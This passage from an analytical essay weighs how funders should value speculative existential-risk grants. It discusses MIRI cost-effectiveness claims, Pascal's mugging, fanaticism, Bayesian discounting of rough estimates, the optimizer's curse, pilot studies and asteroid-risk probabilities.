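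Saving eight lives per dollar, out of seven billion, means cutting the risk of extinction by about one in a billion per dollar. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, so at that rate one year's budget would have had about a 1-in-1,750 chance of saving everyone. A LessWrong reader who did roughly this calculation said the answer did not sound obviously crazy.

The 1-in-1,750 chance looks less modest beside the 7% risk from AI. It is 0.057 percentage points, or about 1/120 of that risk. Salamon's figure therefore implied that an organisation with four full-time employees could remove almost 1% of the risk from AI every year. At a constant rate, about $61 million would remove all of it. The rate might not have stayed constant, since early money may well do more good than later money. Even so, the estimate depended more on a very high opinion of what the institute could do than on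 the size of the catastrophe.

Salamon had told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and guesses. She wanted people to write down rough numbers and refine them if the stakes looked high. But she also said the bargain seemed robust, and that even a slower takeoff might make it only about ten times worse.

In 2013 Alexander Kruel, a blogger and critic of the institute, published the line "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" under Salamon's name. Muehlhauser objected that Kruel had left out her warnings. He said he definitely disagreed with her about robustness, but pointed out that charity evaluators had also made overconfident claims, such as GiveWell's 2009 estimate that one health charity would save lives for under $1,000 each. One of Salamon's defenders argued that her figure described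 the value of reducing AI risk in general, and that donating to the institute was only one way to do that. Salamon replied that the question seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009. Her estimate was now lower but still high, and she would not call any particular calculation robust.

Kruel's version made her sound more certain than she had been. But she had given a figure per $100 of funding and then recommended funding the institute, so listeners had reason to connect the two.

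*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong post based on an evening's discussion at a rationality camp, reached a similar result by a different method. It assumed a 10% danger from AI, and that one researcher, chosen at random, would make the decisive breakthrough. It also assumed that humanity would survive if that researcher took safety seriously, and that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade another 30% of researchers to do so. Under these assumptions, spending $10 million would cut the danger by three percentage points, or three in a billion per dollar. The post equates this to "a little over two expected lives" per dollar, but for a population of seven billion the correct figure is 21.

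The writer was "instantly suspicious" of such a good bargain and looked for a mistake that would make it a thousand times worse, but found none. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was obvious. He argued that a researcher who worries about safety doesn't necessarily know how to build a safe AI, and may be able to do nothing better than stop. The next researcher would then make the breakthrough, so persuasion would mostly just delay it. Another commenter observed that careful projects are slower, so the first to succeed would probably be a reckless researcher rather than a random one. Both objections concern whether the money would produce the result, which is where the model had the least evidence, rather than the number of lives at stake or the chance of danger.

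### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had already named the problem with relying on stakes alone. In his blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one fewer arrow, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it.

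The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. People often answer the wager by objecting to its use of infinite value, or by pointing out that many possible gods would reward opposite behaviour. The first objection doesn't apply to the mugger's threat, which is finite, and Yudkowsky doubted that the opposing possibilities would cancel out exactly.

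Yudkowsky posed the case as a problem in AI design. A standard formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. But a short formula can describe a gigantic number. Adding an arrow, in Knuth's up-arrow notation, to the number of threatened victims might take ten more bits. That would make the threat about a thousand times less probable, but the number of victims would become too large to write out. An AI that followed this rule and maximised expected value would obey whoever made the most extravagant threat. Yudkowsky had no solution, but wrote that he would sooner question his understanding of rationality than pay.

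Bostrom (2009) presents the problem as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the probability of repayment at 1 in 10 quadrillion, however large the promise. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one he gives up. Pascal finds no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

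Pascal goes wrong when he commits to a fixed probability before he hears the final offer. He was more careful earlier, when the mugger raised the promised repayment from 100 livres to 20,000 and Pascal said the larger sum was much less likely to arrive. Funders can use the Bayesian adjustment to treat very large estimates with the same suspicion.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post, criticizes the now common use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines low odds with huge stakes. The original mugger also invents the stakes, whereas Bostrom based his on the number of stars and the future of the Earth. That difference is real, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a philosophical dialogue, the mugger asks for a pint of beer in a pub. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute but real chance that an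 everyday act affects it. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake and buying the pint has a 1-in-10¹⁵ chance of saving them, buying it saves ten lives in expectation.

GiveWell and the institute agreed that a tiny chance of preventing extinction was no basis for a donation. In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky said some people had told him that he did not need to be convinced by the team or its approach, because the project was worthwhile "even at an infinitesimal probability of success". He called this a Pascal's mugging and rejected it. The institute's representatives replied, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't."

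The subject came up again in the 2014 conversation between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Karnofsky recalled his frustration in arguing with LessWrong readers. When he said the case for the institute was weak, they answered, in his paraphrase, "But if there's even a chance!" He considered that reasoning invalid and noted that Yudkowsky did too. Yudkowsky added that his own best answer to the mugging had few or no implications for present-day existential risks.

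Karnofsky also refused to name a probability, saying he had "no clue" how likely humanity was to colonise the stars. He was not confident enough to put the chance below 1 in 10 billion, but did not accept that a higher figure would oblige him to fund the far future. He compared himself to a dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week helping it as much as possible. Karnofsky would tell the dentist to spend the week on dentistry. Likewise, a donor who had studied malaria but not extinction should give to malaria charities until they learned more.

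Yudkowsky thought it "wildly unreasonable" to expect the charity with the best short-term record to also be the best one for the far future. He found the claim about what an uninformed donor should do much more reasonable. It is a good rule for someone with $10,000 to give in December and no time for research. A foundation has less reason to rely on it, because its paid staff can do the research.

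### The value of one vote

A grant can have a tiny chance of preventing extinction for two very different reasons. The danger may be extremely improbable, like the threat in Pascal's mugging, or it may be quite likely, with the grant only a small part of the effort to reduce it.

Voting is a familiar example of a small chance of making a large difference. Suppose one voter has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would benefit each of 20 million citizens by $1,000. The vote is then worth $2,000 to the country in expectation. People dispute such estimates, but nobody calls this argument for voting a Pascal's mugging, because the election is certainly taking place and enough votes will certainly settle it.

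The next table compares two invented grants of $500,000 that have the same chance of preventing a catastrophe.

| | Likely danger, small contribution | Far-fetched danger, complete cure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger is real | 1 in 10 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Share of the danger that one grant removes | 1/40,000 | All of it |
| Chance that one grant prevents the catastrophe | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
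| Chance that 20,000 such grants prevent it | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400,000 |

In the first column, many donors acting together have a reasonable chance of success. In the second, they could spend $10 billion and would almost certainly waste it, because all the grants depend on the same improbable premise. A very large foundation that could fund the whole programme in the first column would have a 1-in-20 chance of success, and businesses sometimes accept worse odds.

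Salamon's estimate belongs in the first column because she thought the danger fairly likely and got the one-in-a-billion figure by dividing the credit for reducing it among individual dollars. It is unfair to reject her argument just because the chance per dollar was tiny, since dividing any charity's budget into small enough units would make the chance of success per unit look tiny.

The comparison with voting supports her argument only if research contributions add up as votes do. Every valid ballot adds to the total, but a research result may add nothing. If developers never build the kind of agent that a theorem describes, neither that theorem nor a thousand more about the same agent will contribute anything. A funder should therefore identify the largest group of projects that would succeed or fail together and estimate the whole group's chance of success. If that chance is 5%, supporting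 the group doesn't require an unusual theory of rationality. If a billion dollars' worth of similar work would still have only a one-in-a-billion chance, the proposal is much closer to the mugger's, even if the danger from AI is certain.

A voter also knows which candidate the vote will help, whereas research meant to reduce the danger can make it worse. The smaller the expected benefit, the less confident a funder can be that it outweighs the possible harm.

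If the danger is not tiny, the case for spending on it doesn't depend on counting future generations. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of economic output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its annual output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones concludes that spending 5% of output a year on catastrophic AI risk could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. A country might therefore have good reason to pay trillions of dollars to remove the danger, but no reason to pay a particular theorist $80,000 if the work wouldn't help reduce it.

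### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Some proposals would have only a tiny chance of success no matter how much funding they received. Philosophers disagree about whether a large enough payoff could justify funding them.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, and the person accepts. The devil keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent. After 693 trades, the ticket has about an even chance of working. After 50,000, it promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

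Any theory of how to value risky prospects must do one of three things here:

- It can be *reckless* and approve of the whole series, giving up a certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a much larger one.
- It can be *timid* and reject some trade in the series, so that no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It can deny *transitivity*, the rule that an option better than B must also be better than anything B improves on.

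The reckless option is nearly the same as what other philosophers call *fanaticism*. Maximising expected value leads to it whenever value has no upper limit, as in the common form of utilitarianism that counts every additional happy life equally.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts that a tiny chance of preventing extinction can justify a grant, because the alternatives seem worse. One alternative is to put a ceiling on value, so that extra lives eventually add almost nothing. But if people in other times and places count toward the total, their lives affect how close the world already is to the ceiling, and the value of a grant could then depend on how many people flourished in ancient Egypt. A forum *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper notes that this objection assumes that outcomes are better when they contain more total value. A funder who rejects that assumption can avoid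 the objection, but also loses the usual reason for giving great weight to astronomical numbers of lives.

Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to judge similar gambles inconsistently or let a tiny change in probability reverse their judgement. They may also decline to rank two options even though they know they would prefer the first whatever else they learned.

Beckstead and Thomas have an even simpler argument against timidity. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9% chance of saving lives would be no better, however many lives it saved. If the prize is changed so that 99 wins out of 100 save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999, the raffle is clearly better. The next change makes these numbers 100,000 and 998, the one after that makes them a million and 997, and so on. After 1,000 improvements, the raffle has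 a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step made the raffle better, the last version must be better than the first, which contradicts the theory.

Recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any finite good. A funder who followed such a theory consistently would fund any religion or speculative physics that offered some chance of infinite happiness before funding work to prevent extinction. And if a person is unsure which theory of value is correct and handles that doubt by maximising expected utility, giving recklessness any credence at all makes their own choices reckless.

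Many people would rather ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that they should count as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who recently defended the idea, calls it *Nicolausian discounting*. Beckstead and Thomas find the usual version "fatally flawed" because describing outcomes in enough detail can make every one of them improbable. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different lives, each with a probability near zero. Ignoring them all would make the 50% chance worthless.

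They suggest a better version, *tail discounting*, which sorts outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small fraction at each end except to break ties. It gives the same answer however finely someone describes the outcomes. But it is still timid, so the argument about the raffle applies to it. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that people who discount small probabilities can be vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave them worse off.

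Ignoring small probabilities also creates a practical problem for funders, because the decision can depend on how a project is divided. Suppose a foundation ignores any chance below one in a million. It would consider a $500,000 grant with a 1-in-400,000 chance of preventing extinction. If the applicants split the project into five grants of $100,000, each has a 1-in-2-million chance and the foundation ignores all five. Under the same rule, most people would not vote, because their chance of deciding an election is too small. Any threshold a funder uses should apply to the whole group of projects that succeed or fail together.

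None of these theories gives a comfortable answer in every case. Fanaticism is a poor basis for choosing grants, though Wilkinson's defence of it is stronger than most people first assume. Every applicant can appeal to a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and a funder cannot measure which of these chances are larger, so a proposal that can be justified only by fanaticism gives the funder no reason to prefer it to thousands of others.

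### How long would the saved future last?

The astronomical figures also assume that humanity will survive for a very long time once it is past the danger from AI. Thorstad argues that this assumption fits badly with the belief that existential risk is high. If humanity faces a serious danger every century, it may survive this century only to meet disaster in a later one.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century, and let *v* be the value of one century of human life. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01 × *v*/*r*. With ten billion lives per century, the results are:

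| Risk in every century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Value of a one-point cut now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 500 million lives |
| 1% | 100 | 10 billion lives |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 trillion lives |

With 10¹⁶ future lives, Bostrom's figure for a one-percentage-point cut would be 100 trillion lives, 200,000 times the value in the first row. Removing this century's risk completely is worth *r* × *v*/*r*, or exactly one century of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 50%, so in this model a more pessimistic estimate of the risk does not increase the benefit of eliminating it.

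The usual reply is that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, which some writers call the *time of perils*. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% in every later one, a one-percentage-point cut now is again worth a trillion lives. Yudkowsky's early plan depended on this kind of belief, because he expected a friendly superintelligence to protect humanity from later dangers. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk. At the least, a donor who relies on the largest numbers has to add another contested premise about the distant future to the argument.

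Salamon's calculation doesn't depend on this premise, since it counted only people already alive. With eight billion people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Averting that many deaths with bed nets would cost about $328 billion at GiveWell's cost per death averted, if there were that many malaria deaths to prevent. A funder could therefore pay billions of dollars for a one-point cut without counting future generations, if it had good reason to think the research would achieve it.

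## How much should a rough estimate of a grant's value be discounted?

An estimate of how far a research grant will cut the risk of extinction is usually several guesses multiplied together. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that a donor should combine such an estimate with a *prior*, meaning what they believed about such grants beforehand, and rely more on the prior the rougher the estimate is. Statisticians call this correction a *Bayesian adjustment*. His reason was that very large benefits are rare, so when a rough calculation shows one, a mistake in the calculation is often the more likely explanation. He argued that the correction is needed even if the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high, which donors often give as a reason to treat a rough estimate as the grant's expected value.

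Karnofsky gave the example of choosing between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The website BeerAdvocate applied the same idea by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. Under this rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88.

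### Amodei's formula

Charities have no review count, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to work out an equivalent. Suppose the donor's prior follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* (a measure of spread). The estimate is *e*, and its error also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation *t*. Bayes' rule then gives

revised mean = (*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

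This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). Karnofsky set *m* to 0 and *s* to 1, so that 0 stands for an average grant and 1 for a grant better than about 84% of the others. If someone then estimates that a grant is worth 10, the donor should believe the following:

| Error in the estimate | Revised value of the grant |
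|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Karnofsky thought that back-of-the-envelope estimates of a charity's value usually resemble the bottom row, because the true figure could easily be zero or twice the claim. If the error always equals the claim, X, the formula reduces to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then discounted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger claims count for less. Karnofsky offered this as an answer to Pascal's mugging.

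He contrasted the formula with the common habit of multiplying a doubtful estimate by some small number. A donor who does this and is 99.99% sure that an estimate is worthless will still value a claim of one million at 100. The discount stays the same however large the claim is. Under the formula, the same claim is worth about a millionth.

More evidence can reduce the discount on a high estimate. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, published three months later, Karnofsky considered K independent, equally rough estimates that all give the same figure, X. The revised value is then KX/(X² + K). For a claim of 10, four estimates raise the revised value from 0.1 to about 0.4, and a hundred raise it to 5. Real estimates are seldom independent, because they tend to share data and simplifications. Karnofsky advised checking a charity's account against reality from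 as many angles as possible, as an investigative journalist would, and no longer ranking charities by estimated value once they pass a reasonable threshold.

### Objections to the formula

When GiveWell's argument appeared on LessWrong, Yudkowsky objected to the example in which an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. That answer is five standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate, so it is very unlikely under either. Someone who found such a conflict should suspect that the prior or the stated error was wrong, instead of averaging the prior and the estimate. Karnofsky's chart was an illustration, but the objection applies to anyone who uses the formula for a real grant.

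Carl Shulman objected to using a normal distribution as the prior. A normal distribution has *thin tails*, which means extreme values are extraordinarily rare. It puts the chance of a charity four standard deviations above average at one in tens of thousands, and seven at one in hundreds of billions. But smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, which bred higher-yielding crops, did vastly more good than typical charity. No real-world evidence is precise enough to overcome such a prior, because fraud or systematic error will always be a likelier explanation for an extreme result. A donor who applied the prior strictly would have rejected smallpox eradication, and would have to deny even in hindsight that it was so valuable.

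He added an argument about asteroids. For a few million dollars a year over about two decades, astronomers found and tracked 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. If humanity has a long future, that project was immensely cost-effective. Anyone certain that no charity can be immensely cost-effective must therefore conclude that humanity has no long future. Shulman called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and meant it as a reason to reject the prior, because nobody should be able to deduce that humanity is doomed from beliefs about charities alone.

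Karnofsky agreed that nobody should use a normal prior for lives saved, and suggested a log-normal one, in which the number's order of magnitude follows a bell curve. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, thought that even this made the best projects too improbable. He also doubted that errors grow as fast as claims do. If the error grew only with the square root of the claim, a claim of X would be revised to X/(X + 1). A claim of 100 would still be discounted heavily, to 0.99, but a larger claim would never be worth less than a smaller one.

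In a reply under GiveWell's second post, Karnofsky said he thought the crucial question in this dispute was whether the probability of having at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. Suppose the evidence is too weak to distinguish a huge impact from a modest one. If grants ten times as good are twenty times as rare, each tenfold step up adds half as much to the expected value as the step before, and extreme claims hardly matter. If they are only five times as rare, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and extreme claims dominate the expected value. Nobody has the data to say which case applies to research on existential risk.

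Some proposals are also likely to be either worthless or extremely valuable, with little chance of anything in between. When GiveWell's second post appeared on LessWrong, a reader described a hypothetical charity claiming to have a safe HIV vaccine that costs $20 a dose. The claim is probably a lie or a mistake, but if it is true, the charity is extremely good. A vaccine that sometimes works and costs $4,000 is much less likely than either. A single bell curve would put most of the probability on these intermediate outcomes, whereas the donor needs to know how likely the claim is to be true. Proposals to prevent extinction are often like this, so the formula fits them poorly.

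Choosing a prior is also difficult. Unlike BeerAdvocate, which can calculate the average score of its beers, a donor doesn't know the average value of a charity, or whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all attempts to do good. David Barry, commenting under the first post, showed how much such choices matter. He took a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saved a life for about $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. If 95% of charities lie within a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, saving a life through a typical one costs $4,500. If they lie within a tenfold range, it costs $260. Barry later noted that the $100 figure also needed adjusting. Two donors using the same rule could therefore start from figures that differ by a factor of 17, and neither could prove the other wrong.

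Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, answered the critics by separating how well an action turns out from how good it looked to an informed person beforehand. If a naive investor makes a hundred bad investments, several may still make enormous gains. Similarly, some philanthropy can turn out extraordinarily well without donors being able to recognise it in advance. This is a good reply where success was mostly luck, but it works less well for smallpox, because doctors had used the vaccine for more than 150 years before the final eradication campaign began in 1967, and a careful donor could have seen its promise.

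In the same paper, Karnofsky combined several ways of judging an action and gave less weight to the more uncertain ones. To answer the complaint about thin tails, he used distributions in which extreme values are much more likely. But he reported medians because the means were unrealistically high. Expected value is a mean, and a few extreme cases can raise a mean greatly without changing the median. He said the same points held for means but had not built a version that showed it, so Shulman's objection stands.

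The argument still supports a weaker but useful claim, that a donor can't tell what an estimate is worth without knowing how rough it is. Amodei wrote in 2011 that his mathematics was meant to show that raw estimates mislead, and that computing a real adjustment would be much harder. Karnofsky also denied that the argument ruled out charities working on extinction. He thought a donor who knew the people and the subject well enough could be justified in supporting a charity with a very small chance of success. At MIRI's request, he added that MIRI believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

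### The optimizer's curse

A funder who picks the proposals with the highest estimated value will also tend to overestimate what they are worth, a problem that Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value are unbiased with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will on average be 0.85, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, a forum entry. With thirty such options, it would on average be about 2. This happens even though each estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest one favours options with lucky errors. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", in which the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid is often the one who most underestimated the cost.

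The statistician Andrew Gelman emphasises in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the person choosing may still be making the best decisions available, and that the mistake is expecting too much from those decisions. This is right if all the estimates are equally reliable, but if some are much rougher than others, the ranking itself goes wrong.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, simulates how badly a donor can do by funding the project with the highest estimated effect. The model contains 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" projects, whose true effects come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Estimates are typically off by 50 lives for grounded projects and 200 for speculative ones. Choosing the highest estimate selects a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A donor who instead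 funded the grounded project with the highest estimate would save nearly twice as many lives.

Smith and Winkler's correction multiplies each estimate by a weight, calculated the same way as Amodei's. Grounded projects get a weight of 0.8 and speculative ones 0.2, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded project and 50 for a speculative one. After the correction, the simulated donor chooses a grounded project 90% of the time and is right in 75% of cases.

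These weights depend on the ratio between the spread of the errors and the spread of the true effects. If the true effects of speculative projects also varied four times as much, both kinds would get a weight of 0.8. Supporters of AI safety research can reasonably argue that its effects vary far more than those of health programmes, since a breakthrough might affect everyone alive while most papers affect nobody. A participant in a forum discussion of *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried about the errors instead, because uncertainty about the value of AI safety research is much larger than uncertainty about the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. Both points are probably true, so knowing that a project is speculative isn't enough to set the discount.

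A funder can't look up how widely the true values of grants vary or how widely the errors do. As titotal points out, evaluators see only their estimates, which mix true differences with errors. Estimates can also share an error. If every AI proposal uses the same inflated probability of catastrophe, the proposals may be ranked correctly against each other but all look too good compared with malaria nets.

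A funder can also discount an estimate twice for the same doubt. GiveWell already multiplies the estimated benefit of some deworming programmes by 0.13, because the estimate rests largely on a single experiment. That figure already accounts for much of the risk that the result was luck, and titotal thinks adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake. Likewise, a funder who receives an estimate from a cautious applicant should ask which discounts it already includes.

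### Sequence and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky defended his scepticism with a less mathematical distinction between two ways of reasoning. *Sequence thinking* means making a best guess at each step of one model and accepting whatever conclusion follows, for example by multiplying together the chances that the danger is real, that research can reduce it and so on. *Cluster thinking* looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of each according to how well it would hold up if the person learned more.

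He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research toward settling space. A sequence thinker halves the vaccination estimate for possible errors in the evidence, then halves it again for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter of the original figure. The space estimate is cut successively by 95% for speculative arithmetic, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for unfavourable expert opinion and 95% for a poor record among similar charities, which leaves 1/8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination estimate, which is easy to reach by counting everyone who might live in a settled galaxy.

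A cluster thinker uses the same information but counts the space calculation as only one shaky point in that charity's favour. The vaccination charity has a more reliable calculation, a better organisation, more expert support and a better record, so the cluster thinker prefers it. They give a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times better.

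Karnofsky favored deciding this way mainly because a single missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation, and because successful forecasters usually combine several models without letting an uncertain one dominate. Still, he thought sequence thinking was better for finding neglected ideas and that the world probably had too little of it.

That concession matters for existential risk because the perspectives in a cluster can all fail for the same reason. In 2011, expert opinion, common sense and the record of similar charities all counted against the Singularity Institute. None of this evidence came from people who had examined the institute's arguments closely, so the pieces were less independent than they looked. Cluster thinking protects a funder from relying on a wild calculation, but it sometimes leads the funder to neglect what everyone else has neglected. He told critics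 that to change his mind they would have to reduce the uncertainty in an argument, not just show that it had no obvious flaw.

### Paying for information first

A funder can sometimes pay to reduce the uncertainty in an estimate. Karnofsky noted in 2011 that a very high initial estimate may make further investigation more worthwhile, even if the estimate is too rough to justify a donation. The *value of information* is how much learning something improves a later decision, and a funder can estimate it before paying for a pilot project.

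In an invented example, a research programme costs $3 million. It has a 20% chance of producing $10 million worth of good and otherwise produces nothing. The expected benefit is $2 million, so a funder who pays for the whole programme loses $1 million on average.

Now suppose a separate pilot costing $500,000 would reveal whether the programme works. In the 20% of cases where it does, the funder spends a further $3 million and makes a net gain of $7 million. In the rest, the funder stops. The average gain is 20% of $7 million, or $1.4 million, so the plan is worth $900,000 after subtracting the cost of the pilot.

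Real pilots sometimes give the wrong verdict. The table below assumes that the verdict is equally reliable for good and bad programmes, and that the funder continues only if the remaining $3 million is worth spending.

| How often the verdict is right | Chance the programme works, after a favourable verdict | Average value of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | +$0.90 million |
| 80% | 50% | +$0.14 million |
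| 70% | 37% | −$0.24 million |
| 60% | 27% | −$0.50 million |

If the pilot is 80% accurate, it leads the funder to approve a good programme in 16% of cases, gaining $7 million, and a bad one in another 16%, losing $3 million. The expected gain is $640,000, enough to cover the pilot's $500,000 cost. At 70% accuracy, the information is worth only about $260,000, roughly half its price. At 60%, even a favourable result leaves the chance of success below the 30% needed to justify the full programme, so the funder should stop whatever the pilot shows, and the $500,000 is wasted. The pilot breaks even at an accuracy of a little over 76%.

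The kind of mistake a pilot makes also matters. The plan loses $300,000 on average if the pilot approves every good programme and half of the bad ones, but is worth $200,000 if the pilot rejects every bad programme and half of the good ones. Because most programmes in this example are bad, the funder should prefer a demanding pilot, even if it sometimes rejects a good programme. Applicants have the opposite incentive, since a pilot that is easy to pass will usually bring them more money.

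A pilot doesn't remove the need for a prior either. If the programme had only a 5% chance of working, even a perfect pilot would lose $150,000 on average. The break-even chance is slightly above 7%, so a funder must still decide roughly how far to discount an applicant's optimism.

Pilots of speculative research are especially hard to judge. A year of theoretical work can show whether a team reasons carefully and finishes what it starts, but it may show little about whether future AI systems will fit the theory. Before paying for a pilot, the funder and the applicant should agree on a result that would end the funding. If they can't name one, the $500,000 pilot may still produce useful research, but it won't help the funder decide whether to spend the other $3 million.

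## How can anyone put a probability on a catastrophe without precedent?

A pilot may show that a team works well, but the funder still needs to know the probability of the danger the team hopes to prevent. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting them, while physicists had to rely on theory to estimate the risk from particle accelerators. AI has no such count or accepted theory, and most of the published figures are guesses.

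### Counting asteroids

Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to ruin harvests worldwide, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to larger ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how much energy it would take to darken the sky with dust.

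Astronomers can also look for the dangerous objects one by one. NASA first aimed to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, and reached that goal within a dozen years, according to SciTechDaily. In December 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region. Two decades later, that search is about half done:

| Diameter | Found | Estimated number still to find | Share found |
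|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

These counts come from NASA. In February 2026, its planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, gave a slightly lower share for the 140-metre asteroids, about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026). Near-Earth Object Surveyor, a space telescope built for the search, will launch in September 2027 at the earliest (NASA, *Near-Earth Object Surveyor*, 2026). Its main objective is to find most of the 140-metre objects within five years (Mainzer, 2023).

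A rough calculation shows why the first search was worth its cost, even without counting future generations. Suppose an asteroid a kilometre wide strikes once in 500,000 years and kills a billion people, an average of 2,000 deaths a year. At GiveWell's $4,100 per death averted, preventing those deaths would be worth about $8 million a year, more than the few million dollars a year that the search cost, according to Shulman. At the $10 million that American policymakers place on a life, it would be worth $20 billion a year.

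A search prevents deaths only if it finds an asteroid on course for the Earth and somebody can divert it. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a small asteroid moon by crashing a spacecraft into it, but nobody has a deflection system ready for use. None of the kilometre-wide asteroids found so far is a current threat (Brucker 2026), so the search has not saved anyone yet. It has still cut the expected toll in the example from 2,000 deaths a year to about 100, because only the fifty or so undiscovered objects could now strike without warning. Finding those is worth correspondingly less.

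### When the argument itself may be wrong

Physicists can't count planets destroyed by particle accelerators. When they say that a new machine is safe, they rely on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a reader whose only information is an expert report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The reader wants P(X), which is

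P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. The first half adds only one in a billion, so the true risk is about a thousand times the reported one.

If anything, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is too low. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in every 100,000, but according to one statistical model, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and his colleagues look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be sound but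 the model may omit something important. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of its software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

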